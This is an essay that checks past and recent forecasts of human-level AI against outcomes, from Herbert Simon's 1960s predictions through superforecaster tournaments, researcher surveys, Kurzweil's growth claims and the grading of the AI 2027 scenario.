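Some forecasts of human-level AI are now old enough to check. The best-known ones from the 1950s and 1960s greatly overestimated how fast AI would advance. Since about 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI can do, but not its effect on the economy.

### "Within twenty years"

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". *Timeline of AI timelines* dates the sentence to 1965, which puts the deadline at 1985, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traces it to 1960. Simon was badly wrong on either date. The forecast is less extreme in context, though, because he meant what would be technically possible. His expectation that people would keep the jobs in which machines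 had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face, has held up well.

In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No program was close by 1967, which could have served as a warning about his longer forecasts, and a computer did not beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1962 I. J. Good guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, 16 years away. By 1970 he had changed his mind and expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, 24 years away, give or take ten years.

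Not everyone in the field was so hopeful. In a 1972 poll, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27 percent answered twenty years or less, 32 percent twenty to fifty years, and 42 percent more than fifty. The poll is better evidence than a prediction that writers still cite as typical of the period. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

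The poll's median answer was fifty years, or 2022, as AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out. That was too early, but not absurdly so. The main collection of predictions holds only eleven others from before 1980, and the poll had several times that many respondents. The early field's reputation for wild optimism therefore rests largely on a few confident, often-quoted people.

### A mistake about experts and amateurs

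Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the joke that AI is always about twenty years away. They collected 95 published dates for human-level AI. Of the 62 predictions they counted as expert, 21 (34 percent) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39 percent). A set of 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts' dates were indistinguishable from amateurs'. They also tested the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, and rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

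The finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how people justified a prediction, not who made it, so Good and Ray Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public. Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by who had made them.

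| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, and the cluster is real but modest. The table cannot show which group was right. Researchers who set out to build AGI may know more about it, or may have chosen the work because they already expected it to succeed soon. The collection is also a poor sample. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of a trimmed version came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists and one blogger's interviews.

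Armstrong and Sotala's more lasting point is that experts judge well when they soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone making a twenty-year forecast can't get such quick feedback.

### Kurzweil and American growth

Kurzweil, best known for his predicted dates for AI, also made an economic claim that is easier to check. In a 2001 essay, he wrote that the US economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year because information technology was improving ever faster. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, compares this claim with actual growth, which between 2002 and 2024 exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

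Kurzweil's claim was about what the economy *could* do, so treating it as a forecast is a little harsh. He also expected recessions to be shallow and short, but the one that began at the end of 2007 was the deepest since the 1930s. He left the key paragraph out of later reprints.

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil argues that GDP misses most of what computers have added because so much of it is free. Valuing the time American adults spend on Facebook at the minimum wage gives about $287 billion for 2020, and he puts the benefit of all social media at over $1 trillion. The argument has some merit, but the sums are too small to make up the difference between actual growth and growth of 3.5 percent a year. US growth averaged a little over 2 percent a year from 2002 to 2024. At 3.5 percent, the economy would have ended up about a third larger, and $1 trillion was only about 5 percent of output in 2020.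 It is also not obvious that an hour on Facebook is worth an hour's pay at the minimum wage.

Kurzweil's forecast that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, which Armstrong and Sotala quote, looks far better today than his view of economic growth. Elon Musk has since made a bolder economic forecast. In January 2026, FAI quoted him as expecting double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, or by about mid-2027.

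### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. Their forecasts included when a single AI would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews and quickly learn an old video game. They last revised their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out. Hadshar gives the median dates as 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts.

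Nobody can judge those dates yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome on each of four AI questions.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
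|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A group that gives four events an average chance of 10 percent and then sees all four happen has probably misjudged the pace of progress. The four events are not independent, since faster progress makes all of them more likely, so seeing them all happen is less surprising than it would be if they were unrelated.

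The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend.

The superforecasters' reluctance to extend trends made a large difference to longer forecasts. Hadshar put their forecasts of algorithmic progress and growth in spending on training runs into an Epoch AI model. They expected spending to grow by 6 to 11 percent a year, while Epoch AI's range, based on past trends, was 34 to 91 percent. The model's median date for transformative AI was 2036 with Epoch AI's figures and 2065 with the superforecasters' figures.

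AI researchers made similar mistakes. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded forecasts for the 32 milestones that AI Impacts had asked about in both 2016 and 2022, such as writing a school essay or winning at poker. The 2016 respondents did well, expecting six milestones too early and six too late. The 2022 respondents expected nine too late and none too early. ChatGPT reached five of the milestones about three months after the 2022 survey closed, though respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years. They also predicted that AI would win at poker in 2027, which an AI had already done in 2019.

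Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a length of time that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. In the six years between the two surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, half as far as it would have if respondents had always given the same number of years. Choosing dates this way could explain the errors of both periods, because someone who always says "about twenty years" will be too early when progress is slow, as in the 1960s, and too late when it is fast.

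### One year ahead

At the start of 2025 AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. The 421 people who answered were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress. Half of them thought HLMI would arrive by 2030. Epoch AI scored the results:

| Measure | When they answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
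| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
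| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These benchmark forecasts were good, though the FrontierMath one was partly lucky. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the record from 2 to about 25 percent. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30 percent too low, and the median afterwards was about 10 percent too high. Combining the two sets of forecasts cancelled out most of the error.

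Respondents were much less accurate on revenue, partly because the survey had given them an outdated starting figure. But many also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew almost fivefold. Even from the true figure of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents could also give a range that they were 80 percent sure of. Only 58 percent of those ranges contained the true revenue, compared with 87 percent for SWE-Bench.

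By 2026, even optimists were underestimating AI's progress on benchmarks. Todd, who writes about AI timelines and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd expected 23 percent by the end of 2026, but AI scored 53 percent a year before that. Most other panellists had given lower forecasts than Todd on both benchmarks.

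Todd gives two reasons for these misses. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and Todd did not know whether that would last, so many of the forecasts assumed a pace between the old one and the new one. Todd also underrated small gains in low scores. A rise from 2 to 4 percent is a doubling, and further doublings would bring the score to 8, 16 and then 32 percent.

Not all of Todd's forecasts were too cautious. Todd's forecast that METR's 80% time horizon would be 6 hours at the end of 2026 seemed on track in October, and the forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies may prove too high. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

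### Thirty years early in mathematics

The largest error was in mathematics. Todd notes that in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. By October, Todd adds, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

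Todd had given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. Like many others, Todd thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions that someone has already answered and having a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the progress. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

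Armstrong and Sotala warned in 2012 that the dates of AI advances are unpredictable. They separated "grind", where enough work reliably produces a result, from "insight", which requires an idea nobody has had yet. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, and they took its great age as a hint that a proof was not close. That was sensible when only people worked on such problems, but a problem's age is much weaker evidence of how long AI would take to solve it.

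The miss does not mean that researchers' other dates are equally wrong. The same survey put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2042, twelve years before its date for solving the famous problem, although a machine that does every task better than people would presumably be better at mathematics too. Either many respondents had not thought about the two questions together, or they did not count solving famous problems as an ordinary task. A computer can also check a proof but not economic advice, so a forecaster who predicted too late a date for proofs may not have done the same for advice.

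### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes the steps leading to superintelligence, while most forecasts give only a date and can't be checked until it arrives. In its scenario, AI automates coding at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The group can compare the early steps with actual events and correct the later dates accordingly.

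*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the pace of real progress with the scenario's pace for each measurable prediction. If a quantity takes 16 months to reach a level it reaches in 12 months in the scenario, progress is at 75 percent of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, compared with June for the leading company in the scenario. AI's score on SWE-Bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5 percent.

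The overall pace was about 65 percent. To get this figure, the group averaged each category first so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, would not dominate. A plain average of all 15 gives 75 percent. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. Some of that increase may come from the group dropping the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including the bad miss on SWE-Bench.

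A pace of 70 to 90 percent means that progress is 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario, so events would happen later than it predicts. It doesn't measure the share of predictions that came true or the chance that the scenario will happen. An event the scenario places in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would happen after 23 months at 90 percent (March 2027) or 30 months at 70 percent (October 2027). The delay grows for later events. Kokotajlo's best guess is 75 percent, which puts an Automated Coder in mid-2027, and he uses this as a check on the AI Futures Model.

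The scenario's political forecasts were less accurate. It predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a priority, but the group sees no sign of that. Leopold Aschenbrenner also misjudged China in his essay *Situational Awareness*, which forecast AGI by 2027. He expected secret algorithms to give American companies a lasting lead, but *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* puts the best Chinese models only three to six months behind.

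Marcus criticised *AI 2027* from the start as "a work of fiction, not a work of science". In November 2025, when Kokotajlo said his own dates had moved later, Marcus argued in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that governments and investors had built their plans on a fantasy. Marcus also thinks such stories help AI companies raise money, and that the future was always far more likely to differ from the scenario than to match it.

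Marcus is right that any story this detailed will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. The group that wrote it accepts this, and several members expected the main events to come later than the story has them. The group had postponed its dates, but moved them earlier again during 2026. Marcus's doubt about the ending is harder to answer. The grades so far cover benchmarks, revenue and computing power, which were already growing steadily when the group wrote the story. They provide little evidence about whether AI would go from automating code to superintelligence within a year.

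### Soaring revenue in an ordinary economy

Nearly all the recent misses on benchmarks and revenue were underestimates. Forecasts about jobs and growth were much more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while, and it has. The AI Digest respondents, who underestimated revenue by half, also overestimated how much the American public would worry about technology.

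These results are compatible because AI companies' revenue started so small. Annual revenue of $100 billion is about 0.3 percent of US output, so revenue could grow enormously to reach that level without noticeably changing GDP. If it grew tenfold again, to about 3 percent, economists should be able to see the effects, unless AI were mostly replacing other things businesses already buy.

A forecaster can also build a good record on growth by always predicting 2 percent, but that record will last only until growth changes sharply. In the 2022 tournament, a program that predicted no change did at least as well as individual superforecasters, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. So forecasters' good record on jobs and growth is weak evidence that they understand how AI will affect either. Kurzweil's record is slightly stronger evidence for caution, since computers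 improved enormously for over twenty years while the economy's growth rate stayed the same.

### What a good year is worth

Forecasters who expected AGI soon were not much better than others at predicting 2025, so their record that year is not a reason to trust their dates. Epoch AI compared the AI Digest respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 with those who expected it later. On benchmark forecasts, the first group scored an average of −0.014 and the second 0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. A gap that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

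One reason is that people with different timelines can agree about benchmarks. Ege Erdil has argued that AGI is several decades away, while Lifland's median estimate at the time was around 2031. They differ mainly over how well benchmark scores predict whether AI can replace a worker, so another year of scores would not settle their disagreement. The comparison also covers a narrow range of timelines. Nine in ten respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2040, so the "later" group contained few people who thought it would take until 2060.

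The 2022 tournament had a similar result on a related subject. Forecasters who did well on the questions resolved so far were no more or less worried than the others about threats to humanity by 2100.

Evidence from yearly results could still add up. Suppose short timelines make each year's events one and a half times as likely as long timelines do. Someone who starts evenly split between the two would be 60 percent confident in short timelines after one such year and 88 percent after five. But this works only if the two sides make different forecasts for the coming years, and their benchmark forecasts mostly agree. It would be better to compare their forecasts of whether companies will hand whole jobs to AI, or whether economists will prefer an AI's advice to a colleague's when they don't know which is which.

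Bad short-range forecasts are more informative than good ones. Simon's chess forecast had failed by 1967, nearly two decades before his deadline for all human work, so anyone who noticed could have moved that deadline later. Similarly, the superforecasters who gave an AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning Olympiad gold should probably move their 2060 forecast earlier. It is unclear how much earlier, because an AI can win a medal without passing the other tests in the 2060 question.

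The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and the five AI specialists who answered gave it 9 percent. A "yes" would count against both forecasts, while a "no" would barely distinguish between them, and neither answer would test a twenty-year forecast.
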